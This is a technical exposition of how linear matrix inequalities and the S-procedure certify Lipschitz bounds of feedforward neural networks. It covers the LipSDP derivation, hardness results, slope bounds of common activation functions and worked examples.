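# Linear matrix inequalities for certifying Lipschitz bounds of feedforward neural networks

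## What a Lipschitz certificate states and the mathematics it uses

A feedforward neural network passes its input through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies its input by a matrix of weights, adds a vector of biases and applies a fixed scalar function, the activation function, to every entry. In some trained networks, a tiny change in the input produces a large change in the output. The standard measure of this sensitivity is the Lipschitz constant, the smallest number $L$ for which the output never changes by more than $L$ times the change in the input. A Lipschitz certificate is a proof that this constant does not exceed a stated value. Such proofs help guarantee that small perturbations do not change a classifier's answer, or that a feedback loop containing a network stays stable.

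One family of certificates uses linear matrix inequalities, which are conditions on the eigenvalues of a symmetric matrix with unknown entries. Control engineers developed the theory over several decades for feedback systems. Fazlyab, Robey and colleagues (2019) applied it to neural networks in *Efficient and Accurate Estimation of Lipschitz Constants for Deep Neural Networks*, with a method they named LipSDP.

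### The constant, and why samples cannot certify it

Write the network as

$$x^0 = x,\qquad x^{k+1} = \varphi(W^k x^k + b^k)\quad (k = 0,\dots,\ell-1),\qquad f(x) = W^\ell x^\ell + b^\ell ,$$

with $\ell$ hidden layers, weight matrices $W^k$, biases $b^k$ and activation function $\varphi$. The most common activation is the ReLU, $\varphi(t)=\max(0,t)$. The Lipschitz constant of $f$ in the Euclidean norm is the smallest $L$ with

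$$\|f(x)-f(y)\| \le L\,\|x-y\| \quad\text{for all inputs } x, y .$$

A certified bound is any number that provably is at least this large.

At almost every input, the network has a Jacobian, the matrix of its partial derivatives. The largest singular value of the Jacobian is the most by which it stretches any vector, and the Lipschitz constant equals the supremum of this value over all inputs where the Jacobian exists. Computing Jacobians at many inputs and keeping the largest singular value gives only a lower bound on the Lipschitz constant, because the samples may miss the inputs where the stretch is greatest.

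*Lipschitz regularity of deep neural networks* (Scaman and Virmaux, 2018) shows how far sampled estimates of the Lipschitz constant can fall short. The paper trained ReLU networks on two-dimensional inputs, where a fine grid search over the whole plane is practical. For the ten-layer network, the grid search found a gain of 17.1, compared with 10.04 from the data points alone and 5.77 from simulated annealing, a randomised search for the maximum. Gr searches become impractical above about five input dimensions, and even 17.1 is only a lower bound. Fazlyab and colleagues raise the same objection to an earlier robustness method that estimated the constant from sampled gradients, which scales well but does not guarantee an upper bound. In a safety argument, underestimating $L$ is worse than overestimating it because an underestimate overstates the network's robustness.

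### Why nobody computes the constant exactly

Scaman and Virmaux proved that computing the Lipschitz constant exactly is NP-hard even for ReLU networks with one hidden layer. They reduce from the NP-hard problem of maximising a convex quadratic function $\sum_i (h_i^\top \sigma)^2$ over the cube $0\le\sigma_j\le 1$, where $h_1,\dots,h_n$ are linearly independent vectors of length $n$. The reduction uses the $h_i$ as the columns of $W^0$ and a single row of ones as $W^1$. If hidden neuron $j$ has slope $\sigma_j$, the Jacobian is the row vector with entries $h_i^\top\sigma$, and its squared length is the quadratic. A convex function reaches its maximum over a cube at a corner, where every slope is 0 or 1, and each such pattern of inactive and active neurons occurs for some input because $W^0$ is invertible. The maximum of the quadratic is therefore the square of the network's Lipschitz constant,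 so computing the constant solves the original problem.

Approximating the Lipschitz constant is also hard. Jordan and Dimakis (2020), in *Exactly Computing the Local Lipschitz Constant of ReLU Networks*, showed that, under standard complexity assumptions, no deterministic polynomial-time algorithm provably returns a tight estimate for the 1-norm or the maximum norm. *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (2025) covers the Euclidean norm too, and shows that for three weight matrices, approximation within any factor is NP-hard. The proof takes a network for which it is hard to decide whether the output is ever positive, and appends one ReLU neuron. The new network has a non-zero Lipschitz constant exactly when the old one has a positive output somewhere, and an approximation within any factor must still distinguish zero from non-zero. The same paper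 shows that even for two weight matrices, assuming the exponential time hypothesis (a stronger assumption than P ≠ NP), the exponent of the running time must grow in proportion to the input dimension, as it does for grid search.

These are worst-case results, so good bounds may still be possible for the networks people train. But they rule out a polynomial-time method whose upper bound stays within some fixed factor of the true Lipschitz constant on every network, unless P = NP.

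### The norm product

The simplest certified bound comes from treating the layers separately. If one function stretches distances by at most $L_1$ and the next by at most $L_2$, their composition stretches them by at most $L_1L_2$. A weight matrix stretches by at most its largest singular value $\|W^k\|$, and an activation by at most its largest slope $\beta$, so

$$L \le \beta^{\ell}\,\|W^0\|\,\|W^1\|\cdots\|W^\ell\| .$$

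This is the norm product. For ReLU, $\beta=1$. Scaman and Virmaux also give 1 for the sigmoid, but the exact value is 1/4, as Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan (2026) point out in *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning*. Using 1 still gives a valid bound, but each sigmoid layer makes it too large by another factor of four.

The norm product is cheap and often very loose. A small case shows why. Take one hidden ReLU layer, no biases, and

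$$W^0=\begin{bmatrix}4&0\\0&1\end{bmatrix},\qquad W^1=\begin{bmatrix}1&0\\0&4\end{bmatrix}.$$

Both matrices have largest singular value 4, so the norm product is 16. But the network only multiplies the positive part of each input coordinate by 4, so its Lipschitz constant is 4. The direction that $W^0$ stretches most reaches $W^1$ as the direction that $W^1$ stretches least. The norm product is exact only if each layer's most-stretched direction, after the activations, lines up with the direction the next layer stretches most.

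That alignment is rare. Scaman and Virmaux worked out an idealised case in which every weight matrix has one dominant singular value and random singular vectors. In high dimension each activation layer can then carry over at most a fraction $1/\pi$ of the worst direction, so that five weight matrices, with four activation layers between them, already put the norm product out by a factor of about 100. Trained networks are not random, but the effect is visible in them. On the ten-layer network mentioned above, the norm product is 19,248 against the grid search's 17.1. The authors' own refinement, SeqLip, which maximises over the activation slopes between each pair of neighbouring layers, brings the bound down to 2,463. (Its fast greedy variant searches for that maximum only approximately, so it can come out too low, and what it returns is then no longer certified.)

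Kuang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The multiplicative Lipschitz bound as an inductive bias*, collect reports that the norm product bound is loose by factors from $10^2$ to more than $10^{20}$. They also give an extreme example with two neurons in a row, $y=\mathrm{ReLU}(1000x)$ and $z=\mathrm{ReLU}(-1000y)$. The norm product is $10^6$, but the Lipschitz constant is 0 because $y$ is never negative and so $z$ is always 0.

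Kuang and colleagues think the norm product is better than its reputation, partly because rescaling neurons can improve it. A ReLU commutes with multiplication by a positive number, so dividing a hidden neuron's incoming weights and bias by some $\lambda_i>0$ and multiplying its outgoing weights by $\lambda_i$ changes the norm product but not the function. In the example above, $\lambda=(4,1)$ turns $W^0$ into the identity and $W^1$ into four times the identity. The norm product drops from 16 to 4, which is the exact Lipschitz constant. On a three-layer ReLU network for MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, Kuang and colleagues lowered the norm product from 26.78 to 21.94 in 31 seconds by searching for good scalings. ECLipsE, a layer-by-layer relative of LipSDP, reached a bound of 17.88 on the same network in nearly five minutes. Rescaling alone therefore achieved more than half of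 ECLipsE's improvement on this network. LipSDP in its usual form also looks for one non-negative number per neuron, but it puts those numbers into a matrix inequality.

### Matrix inequalities in two dimensions

A symmetric matrix $M$ is positive semidefinite, written $M\succeq0$, if $z^\top M z\ge 0$ for every vector $z$. This is the same as having no negative eigenvalue. Of the two matrices

$$\begin{bmatrix}2&1\\1&2\end{bmatrix},\qquad \begin{bmatrix}1&2\\2&1\end{bmatrix}$$

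the left one has eigenvalues 1 and 3 and is positive semidefinite. The right one has eigenvalues $-1$ and 3 and is not: the vector $z=(1,-1)$ gives $z^\top Mz=-2$. For a two-by-two matrix it suffices to check that the diagonal entries and the determinant are non-negative. The notation $M\preceq0$ means that $-M$ is positive semidefinite.

A linear matrix inequality (LMI) requires a matrix to be positive semidefinite when its entries depend affinely on unknown numbers. The Lipschitz constant of a purely linear map $f(x)=Wx$ already leads to one. Write $\rho=L^2$. The requirement $\|Wz\|^2\le\rho\|z\|^2$ for all $z$ is the same as $\rho I-W^\top W\succeq0$, and for

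$$W=\begin{bmatrix}1&1\\0&1\end{bmatrix}\quad\text{it reads}\quad \begin{bmatrix}\rho-1&-1\\-1&\rho-2\end{bmatrix}\succeq 0 .$$

The diagonal entries require $\rho\ge2$ and the determinant requires $(\rho-1)(\rho-2)\ge1$. Together they hold exactly when $\rho\ge(3+\sqrt5)/2\approx2.618$.

A semidefinite program (SDP) minimises a linear function of the unknowns subject to LMIs. "Minimise $\rho$ subject to the inequality above" is an SDP with one unknown. Its solution is $\rho\approx2.618$, which gives $L\approx1.618$, the largest singular value of $W$. An SDP with thousands of unknowns has no closed-form solution and must be solved numerically. The average of two solutions of an LMI is also a solution, so the feasible set is convex and any local minimum the solver finds is global.

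The Schur complement is a device for moving terms in and out of a block matrix. If $C$ has only positive eigenvalues, then

$$\begin{bmatrix}A&B\\B^\top&C\end{bmatrix}\succeq0\quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad A-BC^{-1}B^\top\succeq0 .$$

Completing the square proves it. In the two-by-two case with $A=\rho$, $B=3$ and $C=1$, the quadratic form is

$$\rho u^2+6uv+v^2=(v+3u)^2+(\rho-9)u^2 .$$

Choosing $v=-3u$ makes the first term vanish, so the form is non-negative everywhere exactly when $\rho\ge9$. This is the statement that multiplication by 3 has Lipschitz constant 3. ul Abdeen, Kekatos and Jin (2025), in *A Scalable Approach for Safe and Robust Learning via Lipschitz-Constrained Networks*, use the general version,

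$$\begin{bmatrix}\rho I&W^\top\\W&I\end{bmatrix}\succeq0\quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad\rho I-W^\top W\succeq0 .$$

The right-hand inequality is quadratic in the weights and the left-hand one is linear. This difference matters when the weights are unknowns, as they are in training.

### Lur'e's problem, and a network written in its form

Activation functions are what keeps a network from being a linear map, and control theory has an old way of dealing with nonlinear parts. Lur'e's problem concerns a linear system in feedback with a nonlinearity of which one knows only rough limits:

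$$\dot x = Ax+Bw,\qquad v=Cx,\qquad w=\psi(v).$$

Here $x$ is the state of a system such as a steering mechanism, $v$ is a measured signal, and $w$ is the response of a valve or motor with characteristic $\psi$. We know only that $\psi$ lies in a sector, meaning that its graph lies between the lines of slope $\alpha$ and $\beta$ through the origin. For a scalar signal, this is the quadratic inequality $(\beta v-w)(w-\alpha v)\ge0$. The task is to show that the state returns to zero for every $\psi$ in the sector.

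The usual approach is to look for an energy-like function $x^\top Px$, with $P$ positive definite, that decreases along every motion. It requires $2x^\top P(Ax+Bw)<0$ for every non-zero pair $(x,w)$ that satisfies the sector inequality. This condition does not involve $\psi$, so the problem is now only whether one quadratic inequality follows from another.

A network fits the same mould. Collect the inputs of all activation functions in one long vector $v$ and their outputs in another, $w=(x^1,\dots,x^\ell)$. For two hidden layers, and leaving out the biases,

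$$\begin{bmatrix}v^0\\v^1\\f(x)\end{bmatrix}=\begin{bmatrix}W^0&0&0\\0&W^1&0\\0&0&W^2\end{bmatrix}\begin{bmatrix}x\\x^1\\x^2\end{bmatrix},\qquad \begin{bmatrix}x^1\\x^2\end{bmatrix}=\begin{bmatrix}\varphi(v^0)\\\varphi(v^1)\end{bmatrix}.$$

ul Abdeen and colleagues write the network with all the weights in a linear part and all the activation functions in a nonlinear part. Fazlyab and colleagues use a close variant in which the input and all activation values form a single vector $\mathbf x$ with $B\mathbf x=\varphi(A\mathbf x+b)$. Each layer feeds only the next, so one pass through the layers solves the feedback equations.

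There is one real difference from Lur'e's setting. Stability compares a motion with the rest point at the origin, whereas the Lipschitz constant compares two arbitrary inputs. So a sector through the origin is not enough. One needs slope bounds $[\alpha,\beta]$, meaning that every chord of the graph of $\varphi$ has a slope between $\alpha$ and $\beta$. ReLU and tanh have slope bounds $[0,1]$. Let $\Delta$ denote the difference between the values of a quantity at two inputs. Then every neuron $i$ satisfies

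$$(\Delta w_i-\alpha\,\Delta v_i)(\beta\,\Delta v_i-\Delta w_i)\ge0 .$$

This is an incremental quadratic constraint, a quadratic inequality that holds for the differences between any two inputs of a function and between the corresponding outputs. The biases cancel in the subtraction, so a certificate built from these constraints holds for any biases. The inequality to prove, $\rho\|\Delta x\|^2-\|\Delta f\|^2\ge0$, is also quadratic.

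### The S-procedure

We now have one quadratic constraint per neuron and want to conclude another quadratic inequality from them. The S-procedure does this with weights. Let $q_0,q_1,\dots,q_m$ be quadratic functions, and suppose there are numbers $\lambda_1,\dots,\lambda_m\ge0$, the multipliers, such that

$$q_0(z)-\sum_{i=1}^m\lambda_i\,q_i(z)\ge0\quad\text{for all } z .$$

Then $q_0(z)\ge0$ at every $z$ where all the constraints $q_i(z)\ge0$ hold.

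The certificate is valid because every product $\lambda_iq_i(z)$ is non-negative at such a $z$, so $q_0(z)\ge\sum_i\lambda_iq_i(z)\ge0$.

If the quadratics have the form $q_i(z)=z^\top Q_iz$, the condition on the multipliers is $Q_0-\sum_i\lambda_iQ_i\succeq0$, an LMI in the $\lambda_i$. The smallest example is a single activation with slope bounds $[0,1]$. The constraint is $\Delta w(\Delta v-\Delta w)\ge0$ and the target is $\rho\,\Delta v^2-\Delta w^2\ge0$. With one multiplier the LMI is

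$$\begin{bmatrix}\rho&-\lambda/2\\-\lambda/2&\lambda-1\end{bmatrix}\succeq0 .$$

With $\lambda=0$, the matrix inequality fails for every $\rho$ because one diagonal entry is $-1$. For $\lambda>1$, it requires $\rho\ge\lambda^2/(4(\lambda-1))$, which is smallest at $\lambda=2$, where $\rho=1$. The SDP therefore certifies that the activation has Lipschitz constant at most 1, and the proof is the identity $\Delta v^2-\Delta w^2-2\Delta w(\Delta v-\Delta w)=(\Delta v-\Delta w)^2$.

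The converse, that multipliers exist whenever the implication is true, holds for a single constraint if some point satisfies it strictly, $q_1(\bar z)>0$. This is the S-lemma, which Vladimir Yakubovich proved in 1971. *A Survey of the S-Lemma* (Pólik and Terlaky, 2007) gives three proofs. The original proof uses Dines's theorem that, for two quadratic forms, the points $(q_0(z),q_1(z))$ form a convex set in the plane, even if neither form is convex. If the implication holds, this set does not intersect the region where $q_0<0$ and $q_1\ge0$, so a line separates the two, and its slope gives the multiplier. The strictly feasible point ensures that the coefficient of $q_0$ in the line's equation is not zero.

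With several constraints the converse generally fails, and it can fail with as few as two. Pólik and Terlaky reproduce an example with three. The constraints are

$$2.1x_1^2\ge x_2^2+x_3^2,\qquad 2.1x_2^2\ge x_1^2+x_3^2,\qquad 2.1x_3^2\ge x_1^2+x_2^2,$$

and the target is

$$q_0(x)=x_1^2+x_2^2+x_3^2+2.2\,(x_1x_2+x_1x_3+x_2x_3)\ge0 .$$

The implication is true. Any non-zero $x$ can be scaled so that its squares sum to 3.1. Under the constraints, every square then lies between 1 and 1.1, so each of the three products has absolute value between 1 and 1.1. Either none or two of the products are negative, so they sum to at least $1-2.2=-1.2$, and $q_0\ge3.1-2.64>0$.

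Yet no multipliers prove it. Summing $q_0-\sum_i\lambda_iq_i$ over the three vectors $(1,-1,0)$, $(1,0,-1)$ and $(0,1,-1)$ gives $-0.6-0.2(\lambda_1+\lambda_2+\lambda_3)$. This is negative for every choice of $\lambda_i\ge0$, so the combination is negative at one or more of the vectors. None of the three vectors satisfies all the constraints, but the values of each $q_i$ summed over them do, and the multiplier test does not distinguish such sums from values at a single vector.

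A network has one constraint per hidden neuron, so it falls under the general case. Every solution of the LMI proves its bound, but the smallest bound proved this way may be larger than the smallest one implied by the slope constraints. The size of the gap has to be measured.

### From Lur'e to LipSDP

According to Pólik and Terlaky, the oldest result of this kind is Finsler's 1937 theorem that if $x^\top Ax$ is positive at every non-zero $x$ where $x^\top Bx=0$, then $A+yB$ is positive definite for some number $y$. Lur'e and Postnikov were probably the first to use the idea in practice, in the 1940s, though without a well-founded theory. Aizerman and Gantmacher named it the "S-method" after an auxiliary matrix $S$ in the stability calculation, and Yakubovich supplied the theory about thirty years after Lur'e's work.

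The step from sector constraints to constraints on differences also came from control theory. Fazlyab and colleagues take the incremental quadratic constraint from a 2011 paper by Behçet Açıkmeşe and Martin Corless on observers, which are algorithms that estimate the state of a system from its measured outputs. An observer has to drive the difference between the estimated and true states to zero, so constraints on differences suit the problem.

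Work on networks began separately. Szegedy and co-authors used the norm product in the paper that made adversarial examples widely known. By 2019 Fazlyab and colleagues knew of only two methods that gave non-trivial global bounds for fully connected networks with more than two hidden layers. These were SeqLip and a method by Combettes and Pesquet that treats activations as averaged non-expansive operators and requires computation that grows exponentially with the number of layers. Fazlyab and colleagues joined the two lines of work in LipSDP. They observed that the Lipschitz condition is itself an incremental quadratic constraint on the whole network, and that the S-procedure can derive it from the constraints on the activations through a single semidefinite program whose unknowns are $\rho$ and the multipliers. On networks with five hidden layers trained on MNIST, the version of LipSDP with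 one multiplier per neuron gave tighter bounds than both earlier methods.

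## Writing the inequality for one hidden layer

With one hidden layer, the network is

$$f(x)=W^1x^1+b^1,\qquad x^1=\varphi(W^0x+b^0),$$

and the derivation of LipSDP takes only a few lines of algebra. The activation function enters the derivation only through its slope bounds. If those two numbers are wrong, the certificate can be wrong too, even when the rest of the calculation is correct.

### From slopes to a quadratic inequality

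Take a single neuron and two values of its input that differ by $\Delta v\neq0$. Write $\Delta\varphi$ for the difference between the two outputs. Slope bounds $[\alpha,\beta]$ mean that

$$\alpha\le\frac{\Delta\varphi}{\Delta v}\le\beta .$$

A number $s$ lies between $\alpha$ and $\beta$ exactly when $(s-\alpha)(s-\beta)\le0$. Put $s=\Delta\varphi/\Delta v$ and multiply by $\Delta v^2$, which is positive:

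$$(\Delta\varphi-\alpha\,\Delta v)(\Delta\varphi-\beta\,\Delta v)\le0 .$$

If $\Delta v=0$ then $\Delta\varphi=0$ as well, and the inequality holds trivially. This step loses nothing, since dividing by $\Delta v^2$ recovers the slope bounds. Multiplying out, changing the sign and doubling (to avoid fractions) gives the matrix form of the incremental quadratic constraint,

$$d^\top K\,d\ge0,\qquad d=\begin{bmatrix}\Delta v\\ \Delta\varphi\end{bmatrix},\qquad K=\begin{bmatrix}-2\alpha\beta&\alpha+\beta\\ \alpha+\beta&-2\end{bmatrix}.$$

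The determinant of $K$ is $-(\beta-\alpha)^2$, so $K$ has one positive and one negative eigenvalue when $\alpha<\beta$. The pairs $(\Delta v,\Delta\varphi)$ that satisfy the constraint fill the double wedge between the lines through the origin with slopes $\alpha$ and $\beta$.

None of this depends on the sign of $\alpha$. Fazlyab and colleagues still require $0\le\alpha<\beta<\infty$ in the LipSDP paper, because they interpret an activation function as the derivative of a convex function, and such a derivative never decreases. GELU, a common smooth alternative to ReLU, violates this condition because it decreases for inputs below about $-0.75$, although they state that all activation functions used in deep learning satisfy it. Fazlyab, Morari and Pappas (2019) require only $\alpha\le\beta<\infty$ when they define the same property in a companion paper, *Safety Verification and Robustness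 Analysis of Neural Networks*. Xu and Sivaranjani (2025), in *ECLipsE-Gen-Local*, give every neuron its own slope bounds, which may have opposite signs except in the closed-form variant of their algorithm.

### Slope bounds of common activation functions

For a differentiable activation, the tightest slope bounds are the infimum and supremum of the derivative. This is because the slope of every chord equals the derivative at some point between its ends, by the mean value theorem, and every derivative is a limit of chord slopes. If the activation has a kink, the bounds must also include the slopes on both sides of it.

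| Activation | Definition | Slope bounds |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU | $\max(0,v)$ | $[0,1]$ |
| tanh | $\tanh v$ | $[0,1]$ |
| sigmoid | $1/(1+e^{-v})$ | $[0,1/4]$ |
| leaky ReLU, $0<\gamma<1$ | $\max(\gamma v,v)$ | $[\gamma,1]$ |
| ELU, $a>0$ | $v$ for $v\ge0$, $a(e^v-1)$ for $v<0$ | $[0,\max(1,a)]$ |
| SiLU | $v\cdot\mathrm{sigmoid}(v)$ | $[-0.100,\,1.100]$ |
| GELU | $v\,\Phi(v)$ | $[-0.129,\,1.129]$ |

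Here $\Phi$ is the distribution function of the standard normal distribution. The last two rows are rounded outwards, which keeps them valid.

The GELU entry takes a short calculation, which Luo and colleagues write out. With $\phi$ for the normal density, the derivative is $g(v)=\Phi(v)+v\phi(v)$, and the derivative of $g$ is $\phi(v)(2-v^2)$. So $g$ has its maximum at $v=\sqrt2$ and its minimum at $v=-\sqrt2$. The maximum is

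$$g(\sqrt2)=\tfrac12\bigl(1+\mathrm{erf}(1)\bigr)+\frac{e^{-1}}{\sqrt\pi}\approx1.128904 .$$

The symmetry $g(-v)=1-g(v)$ then gives the minimum, $-0.128904$. *Aggregation Buffer* (2025) and *Wolkowicz-Styan Upper Bound on the Hessian Eigenspectrum for Cross-Entropy Loss* (2026) reach the same two values.

Other papers give smaller values for the largest slope of GELU. *GELU Activation Function in Deep Learning* (2023) correctly locates the maximum at $\sqrt2$ but evaluates it as $e/\sqrt{2\pi}\approx1.084$. *CertViT* (2023) reads 1.12 off a graph. *LipsFormer* (2023) gives 1.0998, which is the largest slope of the approximation $v\cdot\mathrm{sigmoid}(1.702v)$. (The derivative of this approximation is the derivative of SiLU with its input scaled by 1.702, so SiLU has the same largest slope.) The slope bounds must be those of the function the code runs, so 1.0998 is correct to four decimals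 if a network's code computes the approximation.

Another mistake is to take the slope bounds from the ratio $\varphi(v)/v$. For GELU this ratio is $\Phi(v)$, which lies between 0 and 1. Those are sector bounds, which limit only the slopes of chords that start at the origin.

### Intervals that are too wide or too narrow

An interval that is too wide still gives a valid certificate. Both 2019 papers list $[0,1]$ for the sigmoid, whereas *Training robust neural networks using Lipschitz bounds* (Pauli, Koch and colleagues, 2020) gives the tight $[0,1/4]$. Xu and Sivaranjani prove that replacing a valid interval by a narrower valid one never worsens the bound. The constraint for the narrow interval implies the constraint for the wide one, so by the S-lemma there is some $c\ge0$ for which the wide quadratic is everywhere at least $c$ times the narrow quadratic. Multiplying each neuron's multiplier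 by its own $c$ turns any certificate for the wide intervals into one for the narrow intervals, with the same $\rho$.

If the slope interval $[\alpha,\beta]$ is too narrow, the proof is invalid, because the quadratic constraint used in the S-procedure fails for some pairs of inputs. The solver cannot detect this error, since the matrix inequality contains only the stated $\alpha$ and $\beta$. For a network of one GELU neuron with both weights equal to 1, the stated upper slope of 1.084 gives a "certified" bound of 1.084, but the function has slope 1.129 at $v=\sqrt2$.

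For the ELU, Fazlyab, Morari and Pappas state slope bounds $[0,1]$ for every $a>0$, but the slope just below zero is close to $a$, so for $a=2$ the interval has to be $[0,2]$.

A misprint can cause a much more serious error. Xu and Sivaranjani write the constraint as $p\,\Delta v^2-2m\,\Delta v\,\Delta\varphi+\Delta\varphi^2\le0$, with $p=\alpha\beta$ and $m=(\alpha+\beta)/2$. For the leaky ReLU they state the correct slopes $\gamma$ and 1, which give $p=\gamma$ and $m=(1+\gamma)/2$, but print $p=(\gamma+1)/2$ and $m=(1+\gamma^2)/2$. With the printed values $m^2<p$, so the left-hand side is positive for every non-zero pair $(\Delta v,\Delta\varphi)$, and any two different neuron inputs violate the constraint. With these values and large enough multipliers, the matrix inequality would "certify" an arbitrarily small positive Lipschitz constant for every network with one hidden layer.

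Some activation functions have no slope bounds of this kind because they act on several neurons at once. MaxMin, for example, sorts neurons in pairs. In *Novel Quadratic Constraints for Extending LipSDP beyond Slope-Restricted Activations*, Pauli, Havens and colleagues (2024) note that one can rewrite MaxMin with ReLUs and apply LipSDP, but the result does not recover MaxMin's known Lipschitz constant of 1. They derive separate quadratic constraints for such functions from properties such as the preservation of the sum under sorting.

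### Adding the constraints

Let the hidden layer have $n$ neurons with inputs $v=W^0x+b^0$. For two network inputs $x$ and $y$, write $\Delta x=x-y$, and likewise $\Delta v$, $\Delta x^1$ and $\Delta f$. Every neuron satisfies its own quadratic constraint. Multiply the constraint of neuron $i$ by a number $t_i\ge0$, its multiplier, and add the results. With $T=\mathrm{diag}(t_1,\dots,t_n)$, the sum is

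$$S=-2\alpha\beta\,\Delta v^\top T\,\Delta v+2(\alpha+\beta)\,\Delta v^\top T\,\Delta x^1-2\,(\Delta x^1)^\top T\,\Delta x^1\ge0 .$$

The bias cancels in the difference, so $\Delta v=W^0\Delta x$, and $S$ becomes a quadratic function of $\Delta x$ and $\Delta x^1$. The inequality to prove is $\rho\|\Delta x\|^2-\|W^1\Delta x^1\|^2\ge0$. The S-procedure requires that this expression minus $S$ be non-negative for all vectors $\Delta x$ and $\Delta x^1$, including combinations that no two inputs of the network produce. With the sign reversed, that requirement is the LMI

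$$M(\rho,T)=\begin{bmatrix}M_{11}&M_{12}\\ M_{12}^\top&M_{22}\end{bmatrix}\preceq0,\qquad\begin{aligned}M_{11}&=-\rho I-2\alpha\beta\,W^{0\top}TW^0,\\ M_{12}&=(\alpha+\beta)\,W^{0\top}T,\\ M_{22}&=W^{1\top}W^1-2T.\end{aligned}$$

This is the matrix in the first theorem of the LipSDP paper. The theorem there also admits certain non-diagonal $T$, which is an error; Pauli, Koch and colleagues restate the result with $T$ diagonal. In that form, if $M(\rho,T)\preceq0$ for some diagonal $T$ with non-negative entries, then

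$$\|f(x)-f(y)\|\le\sqrt\rho\,\|x-y\|\quad\text{for all }x,y .$$

The proof follows the construction. Fix any $x$ and $y$.

1. The slope bounds hold for each neuron and each $t_i$ is non-negative, so $S\ge0$.
2. Multiply $M(\rho,T)$ from both sides by the vector $z=(\Delta x,\Delta x^1)$. The terms containing $T$ add up to $S$, because $\Delta v=W^0\Delta x$. The remaining terms are $-\rho\|\Delta x\|^2+\|W^1\Delta x^1\|^2$.
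3. The output bias cancels too, so $W^1\Delta x^1=\Delta f$. Hence $z^\top M(\rho,T)z=S-\rho\|\Delta x\|^2+\|\Delta f\|^2$.
4. The LMI makes the left-hand side at most zero, so $\|\Delta f\|^2\le\rho\|\Delta x\|^2-S$.
5. Since $S\ge0$, it follows that $\|\Delta f\|^2\le\rho\|\Delta x\|^2$. Taking square roots gives the claim.

A negative $t_i$ would invalidate the first step because it would reverse that neuron's inequality. The proof does not depend on the sign of $\alpha$.

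### What the inequality contains

Neither $b^0$ nor $b^1$ appears in $M$, so the bound cannot take advantage of favourable biases.

Once the network is trained, $W^0$ and $W^1$ are fixed, and every entry of $M$ is an affine function of $\rho$ and $t_1,\dots,t_n$, so minimising $\rho$ subject to $M(\rho,T)\preceq0$ and $t_i\ge0$ is a semidefinite program. For a network with 784 inputs, as for MNIST images, and 100 hidden neurons, $M$ has 884 rows and the program has 101 unknowns. The number of outputs does not affect the size of $M$ or the number of unknowns, because $M$ depends on $W^1$ only through the product $W^{1\top}W^1$.

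The lower right block shows how large the multipliers have to be. It must itself be negative semidefinite, so $2T\succeq W^{1\top}W^1$. In particular, each $t_i$ must be at least half the squared length of the $i$-th column of $W^1$, which holds the outgoing weights of neuron $i$. But larger multipliers also enlarge the off-diagonal blocks, and $\rho$ has to compensate for these. For ReLU the trade-off has an explicit form. If $2T-W^{1\top}W^1$ has only positive eigenvalues, the Schur complement shows that the smallest admissible $\rho$ for a given $T$ is the largest eigenvalue of

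$$W^{0\top}T\,(2T-W^{1\top}W^1)^{-1}\,TW^0 .$$

A reader who receives a ReLU certificate can recompute $\rho$ from $T$ with this formula, without a semidefinite solver.

The slope bounds can differ between neurons. With the bounds $[\alpha_i,\beta_i]$ used by Xu and Sivaranjani, $\alpha\beta T$ becomes the diagonal matrix with entries $\alpha_i\beta_it_i$, $(\alpha+\beta)T$ becomes the diagonal matrix with entries $(\alpha_i+\beta_i)t_i$, and the proof stays the same. Their matrix looks different because they maximise $F=1/\rho$. Dividing $-M$ by $\rho$ and writing $\Lambda=2T/\rho$ gives their version.

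Another common form applies when $\alpha=0$. The Schur complement moves the product $W^{1\top}W^1$ into a block row of its own. With that row placed first and all signs reversed, the inequality is

$$\begin{bmatrix}I&-W^1&0\\ -W^{1\top}&2T&-\beta TW^0\\ 0&-\beta W^{0\top}T&\rho I\end{bmatrix}\succeq0 .$$

Pauli, Koch and colleagues use this form because, for fixed $T$, it is linear in $\rho$ and the weights. In *Convex training of Lipschitz-regularized shallow neural networks*, Yin and Lesage-Landry (2026) use it for ReLU networks with a single output.

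Dividing a ReLU neuron's incoming weights by a positive number and multiplying its outgoing weights by the same number can lower the norm product considerably, but it does not change the LMI bound. For a diagonal matrix $R$ with positive entries, this rescaling replaces $W^0$ by $R^{-1}W^0$ and $W^1$ by $W^1R$. If $T$ solves the original inequality, then $RTR$ solves the new one with the same $\rho$, because the new matrix is the old one multiplied on both sides by a block-diagonal matrix with blocks $I$ and $R$. Optimising over $T$ therefore removes the need to search separately for good scalings.

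The LMI can also be written for weighted Euclidean norms. *LipKernel* (Pauli, Wang and colleagues, 2024) uses the more general condition $\Delta f^\top Q\,\Delta f\le\Delta x^\top R\,\Delta x$, where $Q$ and $R$ are positive definite matrices (this $R$ is unrelated to the rescaling above). The matrix $R$ can weight input directions differently, for instance when the inputs have different physical units. In the LMI, $R$ replaces $\rho I$ and $W^{1\top}QW^1$ replaces $W^{1\top}W^1$.

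### One neuron by hand

The smallest network is $f(x)=w_1\varphi(w_0x+b)$ with a single input, neuron and output. For ReLU or tanh, the LMI is

$$\begin{bmatrix}-\rho&t\,w_0\\ t\,w_0&w_1^2-2t\end{bmatrix}\preceq0 .$$

It requires $2t\ge w_1^2$ and $\rho\,(2t-w_1^2)\ge t^2w_0^2$. If neither weight is zero, $2t=w_1^2$ cannot satisfy the second condition, so

$$\rho\ge\frac{t^2w_0^2}{2t-w_1^2}\quad\text{with }2t>w_1^2 .$$

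Setting the derivative of the right-hand side with respect to $t$ to zero gives $t=w_1^2$. The minimum is $\rho=w_0^2w_1^2$, and the certified bound is $L=|w_0w_1|$.

This equals the formal Lipschitz constant, the largest gain when every neuron's slope may take any value in $[\alpha,\beta]$. The gain of this network at slope $s$ is $|w_0\,s\,w_1|$, which is largest at $s=1$. The S-procedure is lossless here because there is only one constraint, so the S-lemma applies.

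The same holds for other slope bounds with $|\alpha|\le\beta$, including negative $\alpha$. The optimal multiplier is $t=w_1^2\,\beta/(\beta-\alpha)$ and the bound is $\beta|w_0w_1|$. The proof is the identity

$$\beta^2\Delta v^2-\Delta\varphi^2-\frac{2\beta}{\beta-\alpha}(\Delta\varphi-\alpha\Delta v)(\beta\Delta v-\Delta\varphi)=\frac{\beta+\alpha}{\beta-\alpha}(\beta\Delta v-\Delta\varphi)^2 ,$$

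whose right-hand side is never negative. For GELU this gives $t\approx0.90\,w_1^2$ and $L\approx1.129\,|w_0w_1|$, which is the exact Lipschitz constant.

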